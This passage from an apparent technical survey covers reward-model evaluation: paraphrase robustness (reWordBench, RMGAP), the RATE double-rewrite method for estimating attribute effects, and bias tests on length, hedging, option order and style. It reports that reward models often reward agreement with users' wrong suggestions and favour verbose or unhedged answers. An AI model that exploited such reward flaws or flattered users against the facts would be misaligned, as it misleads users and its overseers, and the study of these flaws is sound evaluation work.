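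$$\big(r(x,y)-s\big)^2 + \alpha\big(r(x,y)-r(x,\tilde{y})\big)^2.$$

The first term fits the rating, and the second penalises any difference between the two rewards, even one that would not change a ranking. The constant $\alpha$, usually 10, sets the strength of the penalty. The table compares the result with a reward model trained on the ratings alone, averaged over the changes:

| RewardBench section | Standard, before → after | Drop | With penalty, before → after | Drop |
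|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% → 78.3% | 15.3 | 90.5% → 82.6% | 7.9 |
| Chat Hard | 70.6% → 54.1% | 16.6 | 66.4% → 57.7% | 8.7 |
| Safety | 84.6% → 75.3% | 9.2 | 78.9% → 73.1% | 5.8 |
| Reasoning | 86.6% → 65.9% | 20.7 | 84.9% → 69.1% | 15.8 |

The penalised model has a smaller accuracy drop in every section, but part of the improvement comes from its lower accuracy on the original pairs. On Chat Hard, the drop nearly halves, and about half of that reduction comes from the lower starting accuracy. On Safety, all of the reduction does, since the penalised model is less accurate both before and after the changes. Adding the paraphrases as extra training examples also reduces the drops, but by less.

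The training helped with changes that have little to do with paraphrase. When the right answer appeared before the prompt, the accuracy of the model without a penalty fell from 85.5% to 28.2%. With $\alpha = 10$ it fell from 82.6% to 65.8%, and with $\alpha = 20$ from 80.2% to 72.0%. Oddly, the training barely reduced the drop on Chat Hard under paraphrase, from 6.6 to 6.4 points.

The researchers then used both reward models to select the best of 64 answers, and to choose answers for further training of a language model. Judges preferred the penalised model's results in up to 59% of comparisons. This advantage is less certain when the two answers are almost equally long. On pairs that differed by at most three tokens, the penalised model won 58%, 57% and 52% of comparisons in three settings with Llama 3 70B as the judge, but Llama had also written the training paraphrases. With Qwen2.5 72B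 as the judge, it won 50%, 54% and 47%. Each setting had only 100 to 250 pairs, so the Qwen results are consistent with no advantage.

Fixed lists of changes can also miss weaknesses specific to one reward model. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2026) instead searches for variants of an answer that should keep the same label but receive inconsistent rewards, then trains the model further on them. It reports that this improves robustness by 35 to 45% on average without reducing accuracy on ordinary data.

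### RMGAP and reworded prompts

*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) keeps the answers fixed and changes the prompt. Some changes make a different answer the best one, and others only reword the prompt. Each of the benchmark's 1,097 items has four answers that differ in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure. Language models wrote a prompt to suit each answer, then two paraphrases of that prompt, for a total of 12 prompts per item. In one item about armed robbery, a short formal definition suits someone drafting legal documents, and a long casual explanation suits a workshop for teenagers.

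This design prevents a fixed preference from raising accuracy. A reward model that always ranked the four answers from longest to shortest would get exactly half of the pairwise comparisons right and choose the best answer 25% of the time.

The third measure, ranking consistency, is the share of cases in which all three wordings of a prompt produce the same complete order of the four answers:

$$\text{consistency} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\mathbf{1}\big[\pi_i(p_1)=\pi_i(p_2)=\pi_i(p_3)\big],$$

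where $\pi_i(p_j)$ is the order under wording $p_j$. The reward model that always prefers length would score 100%, while random ordering would score about 0.2%. A swap between third and fourth place counts as a failure even if the best answer stays first.

Zhou and Li tested 24 configurations, consisting of eight classifiers, two DPO models and fourteen ways of using language models as judges. Some of the results, in per cent, are:

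| | Pairwise accuracy | Best-of-N accuracy | Ranking consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 69.97 | 49.16 | 57.95 |
| Qwen3-235B, ranks all four answers | 69.77 | 49.27 | 16.34 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, ranks all four answers | 67.83 | 46.75 | 10.08 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, probability of calling the answer good | 66.81 | 43.82 | 34.58 |
| Qwen3-235B, rates each answer from 1 to 10 | 58.08 | 34.61 | 40.01 |
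| DeepSeek-V3.2, rates each answer from 1 to 10 | 52.51 | 29.15 | 42.26 |

Across all 24 configurations, the highest accuracy is 69.97% for pairs and 49.27% for best-of-N. The Skywork model and Qwen3-235B are almost equally accurate when Qwen ranks all four answers, but their consistencies differ by more than 40 points. DeepSeek-V3.2 is more accurate but less consistent when it ranks the answers than when it rates them. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) likewise found that accuracy and stability under paraphrase can diverge in reward models that process images as well as text.

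Paraphrase may not be the only reason ranking judges have low consistency. Zhou and Li shuffled the four answers before showing them to the judge, to reduce any preference for a particular position. If the order differed between wordings, a judge influenced by position would look sensitive to wording. The ratings have a different problem, which is that the accuracy formula counts every tie as an error.

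The Qwen-based Skywork model is slightly more accurate than the Llama-based one here, at 69.97% against 67.99%, although it scored ten points lower on RM-Bench. Adapting to the style a prompt asks for may be a different skill from ignoring style when only correctness matters. The scores do not show which preference causes the errors, because all five style dimensions can vary at once and the wordier styles are also longer.

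The labels in RMGAP depend on language models' judgements about which answer suits which prompt. Two models reviewed the answers and prompts, a third settled disagreements, and the researchers inspected a random fifth of the items by hand. They also required a similarity of at least 0.7 between each prompt and its paraphrases. Even so, a paraphrase can lose the original prompt's tone. One prompt about armed robbery opens with "Hey, could you explain" and is meant to favour an informal answer, but both paraphrases begin with "Please describe". A reward model that ranks a more formal answer higher for the paraphrases may be responding sensibly to the user's tone.

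## Estimating an attribute's effect by rewriting twice (RATE)

Paraphrases and typing errors alter many properties of an answer at once, and reWordBench counts only how many rankings they change. Reber and colleagues designed RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators) to measure the size of a single attribute's effect. The method appeared in October 2024 and at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025. It estimates the average treatment effect from pairs of rewritten answers. The paper contrasts this causal approach with RewardBench, which it calls non-causal. RATE needs no preference pairs because it compares each answer only with other versions of itself.

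### Errors in a single rewrite

The simplest approach is to have a language model rewrite an answer and take the difference between the rewards for the two versions. Reber and colleagues used GPT-4o with instructions such as "Adjust this answer so it's longer, but change *nothing* else." GPT-4o often changed other things anyway. When it shortened an IMDB film review, it also removed leftover HTML codes for line breaks. It tidied the formatting of answers from ELI5, a Reddit forum for simple explanations, and made their tone slightly more formal, whether it was lengthening or shortening them. If a reward model gives tidier text higher rewards, the estimated effect of length will include the effect of tidiness.

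In the paper's example, an answer has the attribute under study and also contains typing errors. GPT-4o removes the attribute and corrects the spelling along the way. When it puts the attribute back, it does not put the typing errors back:

| | Original | First rewrite | Second rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the attribute | Yes | No | Yes |
| Has typing errors | Yes | No | No |
| Reward | −7.6 | −5.6 | −5.6 |

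Comparing the original with the first rewrite gives an estimated effect of −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0 for the attribute, but the original's typing errors cause the whole difference. Comparing the second rewrite with the first gives −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0, because both texts have correct spelling.

According to the acknowledgements, Nikolaos Ignatiadis suggested the second rewrite, originally as a way to check whether the rewrites were perfect. The original and the second rewrite both have the attribute, so if the rewriter were perfect, they would get the same reward on average. In the experiments, the two sets of rewards had different distributions, so RATE leaves the original's reward out of the calculation.

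### The algorithm

1. Label every answer in a dataset as having the attribute ($W=1$) or lacking it ($W=0$). A classifier can do this if the dataset has no labels. For length, a cut-off divides long answers from short ones.
2. Have a language model flip the attribute, for example by making a long answer shorter.
3. Have the language model flip the attribute back in the text it has just written.
4. Score both rewrites, and subtract the reward of the version without the attribute from the reward of the version with it.

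Let $\text{Re}(y,w)$ be the rewrite of answer $y$ that is meant to have attribute value $w$. For the $n_1$ answers that started with the attribute, the average effect is

$$\hat\tau_{\text{ATT}} = \frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{i:\,W_i=1}\Big[R\big(x_i,\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y_i,0),1)\big) - R\big(x_i,\text{Re}(y_i,0)\big)\Big],$$

and for the $n_0$ answers that started without it,

$$\hat\tau_{\text{ATU}} = \frac{1}{n_0}\sum_{i:\,W_i=0}\Big[R\big(x_i,\text{Re}(y_i,1)\big) - R\big(x_i,\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y_i,1),0)\big)\Big].$$

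The subscripts stand for the average treatment effect on the treated and on the untreated. The effect for all answers is their weighted average:

$$\hat\tau_{\text{ATE}} = \frac{n_1\,\hat\tau_{\text{ATT}} + n_0\,\hat\tau_{\text{ATU}}}{n_1+n_0}.$$

The effects on the two groups can differ. Lengthening a one-line reply may raise its reward a lot, while shortening an essay may hardly lower its reward. A developer who fears that a policy will learn to add an attribute would mainly look at the effect on answers that lack it.

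The paper prints ArmoRM's rewards for eight randomly sampled ELI5 answers, with length as the attribute. The last two columns follow from them, calculated before rounding:

| Topic of the answer | Original length | Original | First rewrite | Second rewrite | Effect, single rewrite | Effect, double rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-person shooters | Short | 0.117 | 0.155 | 0.147 | 0.038 | 0.007 |
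| Solid-state drives | Short | 0.134 | 0.174 | 0.163 | 0.040 | 0.010 |
| Aluminium foil | Short | 0.079 | 0.095 | 0.104 | 0.017 | −0.009 |
| Industrialisation | Short | 0.106 | 0.128 | 0.121 | 0.022 | 0.007 |
| Baseball and cricket | Long | 0.140 | 0.133 | 0.125 | 0.008 | −0.007 |
| Gravity | Long | 0.079 | 0.078 | 0.083 | 0.002 | 0.005 |
| The website Digg | Long | 0.137 | 0.113 | 0.110 | 0.024 | −0.003 |
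| Bombing a hurricane | Long | 0.135 | 0.134 | 0.140 | 0.001 | 0.005 |

The estimated average effect of length is 0.019 with single rewrites and 0.002 with double rewrites. The naive estimate, which uses only the eight original answers, is 0.014. Eight answers are far too few to judge ArmoRM, but single and double rewrites also gave very different estimates in the full ELI5 experiment, both overall and within each group.

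Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost about $60. RATE also works for a prompted judge that only picks a winner. The judge sees the two rewrites side by side, and the share of cases in which it picks the version with the attribute replaces the difference in reward.

### Why the errors cancel

To prove that double rewriting works, Reber and colleagues divide an answer into three parts and write it as $Y(W,Z,\xi)$. $W$ is the attribute. $Z$ contains everything that survives rewriting, such as the topic and the language. The remaining part, $\xi$, contains what a rewrite may change by accident, such as spelling and choice of words. Two assumptions are sufficient for the proof:

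- **Additive reward.** The reward is the sum of one term that depends on $W$ and $Z$ and another that depends on $\xi$, so $R = R_{W,Z}(W,Z) + R_\xi(\xi)$, with the prompt left out for brevity.
- **Errors independent of direction.** Every rewrite draws a new $\tilde\xi$ at random from the same distribution, whether it adds or removes the attribute.

For an answer that starts with the attribute, the expected result of a single rewrite is

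$$\underbrace{R_{W,Z}(1,Z)-R_{W,Z}(0,Z)}_{\text{true effect}} + \underbrace{R_\xi(\xi)-\mathbb{E}[R_\xi(\tilde\xi)]}_{\text{rewriting error}}.$$

In the example with the typing errors, the true effect is 0 and the rewriting error is −2. With two rewrites, the expected difference is

$$\big(R_{W,Z}(1,Z)+\mathbb{E}[R_\xi(\tilde\xi)]\big)-\big(R_{W,Z}(0,Z)+\mathbb{E}[R_\xi(\tilde\xi)]\big)=R_{W,Z}(1,Z)-R_{W,Z}(0,Z).$$

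Both rewrites have the same expected error, so it cancels when we take the difference. The estimate for each answer is still noisy because the two draws of $\tilde\xi$ differ, but the average approaches the true effect as the number of answers grows.

The requirement of a fresh random draw is stricter than necessary. The method only needs accidental changes to contribute the same average reward to the first and second rewrites. In one review that the paper prints in full, GPT-4o corrected the typos in the opening sentence but left all the others, such as "aMny ealry reviewers", in both rewrites. These typos did not come from any distribution of GPT-4o's own, but they still cancel because both rewrites contain them.

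That condition would fail if GPT-4o polished a text further each time it rewrote it. Suppose the second round of polish raises the reward by another 0.1. The estimated effect is then 0.1 too high for answers that started with the attribute and 0.1 too low for the others. The two errors cancel in the overall average if the groups are the same size, but each group's own estimate remains wrong.

Additivity can also fail. Suppose that Markdown adds 0.4 to the reward of a long answer but only 0.1 to that of a short one, that length adds 0.2 to the reward of plain text, and that GPT-4o uses Markdown in every rewrite. RATE would then estimate a length effect of 0.5, because the long rewrite gains 0.3 more from Markdown than the short one does. That is correct for answers formatted in GPT-4o's way, which may be what a developer wants to know if the policy writes like GPT-4o, but the effect for the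 plain answers in the dataset is only 0.2.

### What "length alone" can mean

The assumption about direction is less plausible for length than for spelling, because making an answer longer also adds content. The original answer on solid-state drives lists "Smaller form factors available" as an advantage. GPT-4o's longer version adds an explanation, and when GPT-4o shortens that version, the result still mentions that such drives are smaller than hard disks and suit compact devices. Lengthening tends to add information and shortening tends to remove it, so these changes depend on the direction of the rewrite and do not cancel.

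A reward model might add 0.5 for every relevant fact and ignore the number of words. If GPT-4o adds two facts whenever it lengthens an answer and removes two whenever it shortens one, RATE would estimate a length effect of 1.0. This estimate correctly predicts how the reward changes when GPT-4o lengthens an answer, but it doesn't show that the model rewards word count itself.

In one of the paper's examples, the rewrites come closer to changing only the length. The answer explains why shaking one's limbs after a stretch feels good. The original has about 70 words, the lengthened version has 117, and the version made by shortening the lengthened one has 56. All three give nearly the same explanation, and their rewards are 0.113, 0.127 and 0.138, respectively. Comparing the lengthened version with the original suggests that length raises the reward by 0.013, while comparing it with the twice-rewritten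 version suggests that length lowers the reward by 0.011. But the lengthened version contains phrases like "engaging in an action that helps to ease that stress", which many editors would cut. Its lower reward in the second comparison may be correct, because padding makes an answer worse.

"Length alone" can therefore mean repetition, wordier sentences or more detail, and a good reward model might score each differently. Reber and colleagues accept that the instruction to the rewriter defines the attribute, and they consider some ambiguity unavoidable in any study of causes. They recommend reading a sample of rewrites and revising the instruction until the changes match what one wants to study. One could also split the attribute, as *BiasReducer* does with length and verbosity, or run RATE twice, asking the rewriter first to add relevant detail and then to use more words without adding facts.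 It would be reassuring if detail had a large effect and wordiness had none.

The estimate also has no unit, because RATE treats length as either long or short. How much longer the long version is depends on GPT-4o's rewrites. In the stretching example, it is about twice as long as the short version. This makes the estimate hard to compare with one from another dataset or rewriter, where the long version might be three times as long.

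### Tests with a true effect of zero

Testing RATE requires a case where the true effect is known. In one experiment, Reber and colleagues made typing errors correlate with an initial vowel in film reviews, then estimated the vowel's effect on the reward. That effect should be close to zero, because hardly anyone would want a reward to depend on the first letter and a reward model has little reason to learn such a rule. The naive estimate would mistake the effect of the typing errors for an effect of the vowel.

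The paper prints rewards for four reviews that begin with a vowel. The vowel's estimated effect in these four averages −0.018 with single rewrites and 0.0001 with double rewrites. For example, one review opens "Imagine that you aer asked". Its reward rose from 0.064 to 0.096 when GPT-4o replaced the first word with "Picture" and corrected the spelling. The reward was still 0.095 after the second rewrite, which restored "Imagine" but not the errors.

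In the same samples, GPT-4o did not always carry out the instruction. In three of the ten reviews in the paper's table, one of the rewrites has the wrong kind of first letter. For example, GPT-4o replaced "Up until" with "Until", which also begins with a vowel. When a flip fails, the two rewrites do not differ in the attribute, so that answer contributes about zero to the estimated effect. If 30% of flips failed, RATE's estimate would be only about 70% of the true effect.

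The other test of this kind estimated how the length of a film review affects its score from the sentiment classifier DistilBERT. Across eleven samples, the share of long reviews rose from 50% to 100% among positive reviews and fell from 50% to 0% among negative ones. In the most extreme sample, every long review was positive and every short one negative, so the naive estimate of the length effect was actually the effect of sentiment. RATE's estimate stayed close to zero throughout.

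A similar experiment used ArmoRM and 5,148 answers from HelpSteer, a dataset of answers with human ratings. The researchers gradually tied helpfulness to complexity, until every complex answer in the sample was helpful and every simple one was not. Again the naive estimate changed considerably and RATE's did not. A method that isolates the attribute should give a stable estimate, but the true effect is unknown, and a method that always underestimated it by half would be just as stable.

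The tests on vowels and on DistilBERT show that RATE does not report an effect where there is none. They can't show that it recovers the full size of an effect that exists, because a method that halved every effect would still correctly report zero in these tests. Testing for that would require a scorer with a known, nonzero effect, such as a reward model with a fixed bonus added for headings.

### Information that a second rewrite cannot restore

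Printed examples for another attribute, helpfulness, suggest that RATE can miss much of a real effect. One HelpSteer question asks for a numbered list of hits from the early 2000s, and the original answer names five songs. GPT-4o's unhelpful version, "Here are some songs from the 2000s.", omits the titles, so the rewriter can't recover them when it makes the answer helpful again. The new helpful version is a friendlier introduction with no list. The original, unhelpful and new helpful versions receive rewards of 0.102, 0.059 and 0.068, so the single rewrite gives an effect of 0.043, which is almost certainly closer to the truth than the double rewrite's 0.009.

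The same pattern appears in the average over the eight answers that the paper prints with the label "helpful" and the rewards for both of their rewrites. The estimated average effect of helpfulness is 0.038 with single rewrites and 0.001 with double rewrites. The sample is small, and the estimate from the whole dataset may be quite different, but it would be surprising if a reward model barely distinguished helpful answers from useless ones. More likely, the second rewrites were not very helpful either.

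The facts in an answer belong to neither the proof's $Z$ nor its $\xi$, because the rewriter neither preserves them nor replaces them with an equally good random draw. Polish that grows with each round pushes the estimates for the two groups in opposite directions, but lost or retained information can shrink both. If GPT-4o shortens a long answer, expanding it again can't restore every detail, and if it lengthens a short one, the later cut may leave some of the new material in place. In the ELI5 table, the second rewrites of short answers score 0.025 higher on average than the originals, while those of long answers score 0.009 lower. Part of the difference between single and double rewrites for length may therefore be lost signal instead of corrected error.

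GPT-4o was also not given the question when it rewrote an answer. Reber and colleagues chose this setup for simplicity, and they acknowledge that it suits helpfulness less well than sentiment or length. For example, one helpful answer was just "Horse racing". Without the question, GPT-4o treated it as a topic and wrote a definition of the sport as the unhelpful version.

Other attributes are also difficult to rewrite. Language models with safety training tend to avoid making text less helpful, and GPT-4o tended to answer questions it was supposed to rewrite until the researchers told it not to. Two sentiment rewrites changed "always the same size" to "annoyingly the same size" in a question about folding clothes that originally had almost no sentiment. In another case, GPT-4o turned an apology for not understanding the term "task rabbit" into an explanation of it, so the rewrite added an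 answer as well as changing the tone. Reading the rewrites reveals such problems, but the paper doesn't measure how many remain.

### Length bias in FsfairX and two other reward models

Reber and colleagues applied RATE to three reward models that ranked high on RewardBench: FsfairX, ArmoRM and NCSOFT's OffsetBias model. NCSOFT had designed its model to correct several suspected biases of FsfairX, including a preference for length. The researchers estimated the effects of attributes including length, complexity, sentiment and helpfulness, using answers from IMDB, ELI5 and HelpSteer. To compare the reward models, they divided each effect by the standard deviation of the rewards, which gives Cohen's *d*. For example, the eight original ELI5 rewards above have a standard deviation of about 0.025, so an effect of 0.019 would become 0.7 and one of 0.002 would become 0.08.

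For FsfairX, the naive estimate of the length effect was clearly larger than RATE's, though the paper shows the gap only in a chart and does not give the values. FsfairX still had some length effect under RATE, while the OffsetBias model had largely lost it. The OffsetBias model gave lower rewards to complex answers, however. ArmoRM had little length bias and did not penalise complexity.

The researchers conclude that FsfairX's length bias may have been overreported, because non-causal evaluations mix the effect of length with the effects of whatever accompanies it. This could plausibly inflate any figure that comes from comparing long answers with short answers that also differ in other ways, such as the 17-point gap between FsfairX's two length groups on RewardBench.

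The suggestion doesn't apply to all the evidence on length. RM-Bench compares versions of the same answer, so other differences between long and short answers in a dataset can't produce its results. Its rewrites are imperfect too, but GPT-4o wrote most of the originals, so it had less to tidy up than it would in a Reddit post full of abbreviations. RATE's estimate for FsfairX could also be too low, for the reasons in the previous section. The comparison between FsfairX and the OffsetBias model is more reliable than either estimate, because both reward models scored the same rewrites, including any that lost information.

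More recent results on length are mixed, and *One Bias After Another* even describes some reward models as overcorrected.

### Other ways to make the pairs

Later papers have tried to prevent rewriting errors. *RewardExplainer* (2026) starts from two answers with different rewards. A language model finds short passages that show a behaviour, such as a confident tone, in the higher-scoring answer. The method continues only if the behaviour is absent or much weaker in the other answer. The editor then removes the behaviour from the higher-scoring answer and adds it to the lower-scoring one, mostly by changing those passages or the text around the corresponding point. The instructions require it to keep unrelated content, style, length and even errors. Keeping the errors would have prevented the misleading −2.0 in the example with the typing errors. Leaving longer passages of the original text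 intact also means that less information can be lost.

Averaging over equal numbers of edits in both directions can also cancel the error from rewriting, without a second rewrite. If a rewrite adds polish that raises the score by 0.1, a single edit that removes the behaviour makes its effect look 0.1 too small, and a single edit that adds the behaviour makes it look 0.1 too large. These errors cancel only if polish raises scores by the same amount in both groups, which is doubtful when one group scores higher to begin with.

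*DynaCF* (2026) makes counterfactual answers with fixed rules, such as simple substitutions, instead of letting a language model rewrite freely. It discards answers that differ too much from the original. For mathematics and code, important elements such as numbers must also stay the same. Fixed rules can't improve a paragraph's grammar by accident, but it is hard to imagine one that makes an answer more flattering or more helpful, so this approach suits surface features best.

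How good must the rewrites be? *VoirDire* (2026) gives a formal answer for a related problem, in which researchers rewrite answers to learn how the scores of language-model judges move with an attribute that should not matter. Its error term combines noise in the judges' scores, accidental changes to the quality that the judges are meant to assess, and other unintended changes. If $\rho$ is a limit on the size of this error and $\lambda$ is the strength of the weakest intended signal, the estimated pattern of movement differs from the true one by at most

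$$\frac{2\rho}{\lambda},$$

provided that $\rho$ is no more than half of $\lambda$. A difference of 0 means that the patterns are identical, and 1 is the maximum. An error one twentieth as large as the signal thus allows a difference of at most 0.1. The rewrites need not be perfect, but a small attribute effect requires much cleaner ones than a large effect does. The formula does not apply directly to RATE, although the same concern does. An effect of 0.002 on ArmoRM's scale means little if unnoticed changes can easily move the reward by 0.01.

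### Human judgement and the behaviour of policies

RATE does not measure quality, so its estimates alone cannot show whether an effect is a bias. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) added a comparison with human judgement in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. They followed the RATE procedure to make pairs of answers to 100 questions for each of five attributes: length, structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. Three people judged each pair, and the researchers compared the majority's choice with those of reward models and prompted judges.

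The models preferred the more structured version in 89.5% of cases and the more verbose one in 60.1%. The higher figure for structure does not by itself show a worse bias, because people evidently liked the lists too. The reward models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of the pairs for structure, their lowest rate for any attribute. For jargon and vagueness, they disagreed on more than half.

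Their study uses only part of RATE. It always starts from a plain answer, adds the attribute and then removes it, which corresponds to the average effect on untreated answers. It also records only which version got the higher reward, so its rates, like accuracy, don't measure the size of the difference. With 100 questions, a rate of 60% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points.

The attribute is again hard to isolate. Bharadwaj and colleagues describe their length change as padding with redundant phrases, but in their example a short sentence about the benefits of exercise becomes a long one that recommends at least 30 minutes a day and mentions the stress hormone cortisol. The longer text contains more information and more technical vocabulary, and they study technical vocabulary as a separate attribute. People who prefer the longer text may be responding to the added information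 or the vocabulary.

Neither paper trained a policy to see whether the measured effects carry over to its answers. A policy's answers after training depend not only on the strength of an effect but also on how easily the policy can produce the attribute and on which answers it writes to begin with. RATE's averages apply to the answers in the dataset, and film reviews and Reddit posts differ a lot from a chatbot's output. This problem is easier to address with RATE because the method needs neither human votes nor pairs of better and worse answers. Reber and colleagues suggest rewriting answers as they come in instead of using a fixed dataset. A developer could sample a policy's own answers at several points in training, rewrite them twice and check whether the reward for length grows or shrinks as the answers change.

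## Bias tests on reward models with high benchmark scores

The RATE study covered three reward models from 2024. *One Bias After Another* tested five, mostly newer, for biases related to length, overconfidence, agreement with the user, the order of answer options and the style of particular language models. Three belong to the Skywork-Reward-V2 series. The fourth, called AllenAI below, comes from Malik and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI. The fifth, OpenAssistant's old DeBERTa model, is a useful contrast because it scores barely above guessing on RewardBench 2. Figures are percentages unless the row gives another unit.

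| | Skywork V2 Llama 8B | Skywork V2 Qwen 8B | AllenAI Llama 8B | Skywork V2 Qwen 0.6B | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 accuracy | 89.4 | 85.4 | 79.8 | 69.8 | 26.4 |
| Correct answer beats wrong one, normal length | 75.2 | 84.9 | 81.2 | 79.3 | 49.5 |
| Correct answer beats wrong one, verbose version | 67.7 | 71.0 | 56.2 | 67.5 | 83.7 |
| Accuracy lost when the correct answer is hedged (points) | 27.1 | 23.1 | 22.6 | 30.6 | 9.4 |
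| Agreement with a user's wrong suggestion | 30.8 | 23.7 | 58.3 | 43.1 | 63.3 |
| Agreement with a user's correct suggestion | 89.3 | 95.9 | 99.6 | 84.0 | 60.2 |
| Accuracy gap between first and last option, mathematics (points) | 24.3 | 7.5 | 18.2 | 4.4 | 37.2 |
| Mean correlation of reward with a model's style, ignoring sign | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.10 |

The Llama-based Skywork model scores 84.1% on the leaderboard, not the 89.4% given in the paper. The paper's figure is probably an average over prompts instead of domains, since weighting the model's published domain scores by their number of prompts gives about 89%.

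The models' benchmark ranking poorly predicts their results in the other rows. The top-ranked model loses more accuracy to hedging than the two models below it, and among the four newer models it has the largest gap between first and last options.

### Length and hedging

For the length test, the researchers had Llama 3.1 8B Instruct solve school mathematics problems 100 times each. They kept one correct and one incorrect answer per problem, averaging 171 and 184 words. The same model then added explanation and context to the correct answers, which brought their average length to 477 words. A reward model passes if it ranks the correct answer above the incorrect one as often with the original correct answers as with the expanded ones.

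DeBERTa did no better than guessing at normal lengths, but it chose the correct answer 84% of the time when that answer was longer. All four newer models did worse with the longer version, and AllenAI's accuracy fell by 25 points. The researchers attribute these declines to training data that developers had curated to discourage verbosity, but they did not test this explanation by training a reward model without that curation.

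Some penalty for the longer version may be fair, because few readers want 477 words on a school problem, but it should still score higher than a wrong answer. A more serious problem is that the paper does not describe any check that the expanded answers stayed correct, and a small language model may add mistakes along with context.

The hedging test uses fixed wording to avoid errors introduced by rewriting. One version begins "The answer is", and the other begins "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". The questions come from four multiple-choice datasets on mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. According to the paper, a good reward model should give the highest reward to a direct correct answer, followed by a hedged correct one, a hedged wrong one and a direct wrong one.

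The reward models usually scored direct wrong answers higher than hedged wrong ones. The Llama-based Skywork model scored the hedged version of a wrong answer higher on only 0.7% of the mathematics questions. When the correct answer was hedged and the wrong one was direct, it scored the correct answer higher on 26.5% of those questions. The AllenAI model was an exception on the PlausibleQA dataset, where it scored the hedged version of a wrong answer higher in 62.6% of cases.

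In a related test, the researchers appended "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to correct answers and recorded which label earned the highest reward. That label should be "high" on questions where the reward model can pick out the correct answer and "low" on other questions. The correlation between the highest-reward label and the model's ability to pick out the correct answer was 0.35 for the Llama-based Skywork model, 0.18 for the larger Qwen-based one and zero for DeBERTa.

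### User suggestions and the order of options

To test for sycophancy, the researchers added a sentence to the prompt in which the user suggests an answer. They used only questions that the reward model had answered correctly without a suggestion, so a switch to the user's wrong answer can't be explained by an inability to answer the question. The newer models switched in 24 to 58% of cases. The rate also depends on the subject. For the Llama-based Skywork model, it was 51.0% in mathematics and 11.7% on PlausibleQA.

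However, the suggestion also puts one of the answers in the prompt. A reward model that favours words from the prompt would behave the same way even if it had no tendency to agree with people. A prompt that mentions the same answer without endorsing it, or attributes it to somebody who is usually wrong, would help separate these explanations.

A standard reward model scores each answer separately, so the researchers tested for order bias in the options listed inside a prompt. They moved the correct option to different places in the list and compared accuracies. DeBERTa favoured the last option, while the newer models tended to favour the first. The top model's accuracy gap was 24.3 points on mathematics but zero on BigBench, a mixed collection of reasoning tasks, so a single average across datasets would hide much of the bias.

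### Familiar style

The test for style used 4,800 answers to real chatbot prompts. For each of ten language models, the researchers calculated each answer's probability per byte under that model and subtracted the median for the other nine. They then correlated this relative probability with the reward. The average correlations are weak, but individual ones reach 0.37.

This test does not alter the answers, so it has the same weakness as the naive difference in means. All five reward models gave higher rewards to text typical of Qwen2.5-7B, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. The two 8-billion-parameter Skywork models had nearly the same correlation, 0.25 with a Llama base and 0.24 with a Qwen base. A preference for text from a reward model's own family would have given the Qwen-based model a higher correlation. Answers typical of Qwen2.5-7B may be better or longer than the others.

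### Subtracting a direction

*One Bias After Another* also proposes a correction that requires no retraining. A reward model turns a prompt and answer into a list of numbers, the hidden state $h$, from which its last layer computes the reward. The researchers average the hidden states of examples with an attribute, such as verbose answers, and of examples without it. The difference between the averages, scaled to length 1, is a direction $p$. They then subtract the part of each hidden state that lies along this direction:

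$$h' = h - \alpha\,(p \cdot h)\,p,$$

where $\alpha$ is the strength of the correction, usually 1. If the last layer is linear, so that $r = w \cdot h$ for a list of weights $w$, the corrected reward is

$$r' = r - \alpha\,(p \cdot h)(w \cdot p).$$

The correction therefore changes the reward only if $w \cdot p$ is nonzero, meaning the last layer uses the direction. It may also remove useful information, because verbose and concise answers differ in more than length.

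With the length correction, accuracy on verbose correct answers rose from 56.2% to 75.5% for the AllenAI model and from 71.0% to 81.4% for the larger Qwen-based Skywork model. The Llama-based Skywork model improved by only two points. DeBERTa's accuracy fell from 83.7% to 46.6%, which suggests that its original score came from a preference for longer answers.

The hedging correction nearly eliminated the loss of accuracy on hedged correct answers, but it also made the Llama-based Skywork model less likely to prefer a direct correct answer to its hedged version, even though the paper ranks the direct version higher. On questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the model preferred the direct version in 99.7% of the cases it could judge correctly before the correction and in 65.4% afterward.

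The method did not work for sycophancy. On mathematics, the correction raised AllenAI's agreement with wrong suggestions from 75.6% to 88.7%. On questions it had originally got wrong, its agreement with helpful suggestions fell from 96.3% to 27.6%. The researchers conclude that a single direction cannot separate agreement from useful signals in the hidden state because the two are too closely tied.

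They also used the length-corrected models to choose among 64 answers to each mathematics problem. Mean accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%, but the whole gain came from DeBERTa, which improved from 32.8% to 36.4%. The other four models' scores changed by at most 0.2 points. On general chat questions, a judge that adjusts for length preferred the corrected selections for four of the five reward models, by small margins except for DeBERTa. AllenAI's corrected selections won only 46.2% of comparisons.

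### Encoded attributes and the reward

A reward model's hidden state contains more information than the model uses to compute the reward. Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced MRMBench in *Probing Preference Representations* to test what reward models encode about six properties: harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They leave the reward model unchanged and train a separate linear classifier on its hidden states, using roughly 10,000 to 15,000 labelled answers for each property. The benchmark score is the classifier's accuracy on about 1,000 new answers.

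A classifier can score highly at detecting a property in a reward model's hidden state even if the property does not affect the reward. Suppose a hidden state has two numbers, one for correctness and one for length. A short correct answer has the state (2, 3) and a long one has (2, 6). If the last layer gives correctness a weight of 1 and length a weight of 0, both answers get a reward of 2, although a classifier can predict their lengths perfectly from the states. If the weight on length is 0.5 instead, the rewards are 3.5 and 5, but the classifier's accuracy is unchanged.

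*One Bias After Another* trained classifiers to distinguish verbose from concise answers using reward models' hidden states. The verbose answer got the higher classifier score at least 99.6% of the time for the four newer reward models and 83.7% of the time for DeBERTa. Information about length was thus least accessible in DeBERTa's hidden states, but DeBERTa's accuracy changed the most when the correct answer became longer.

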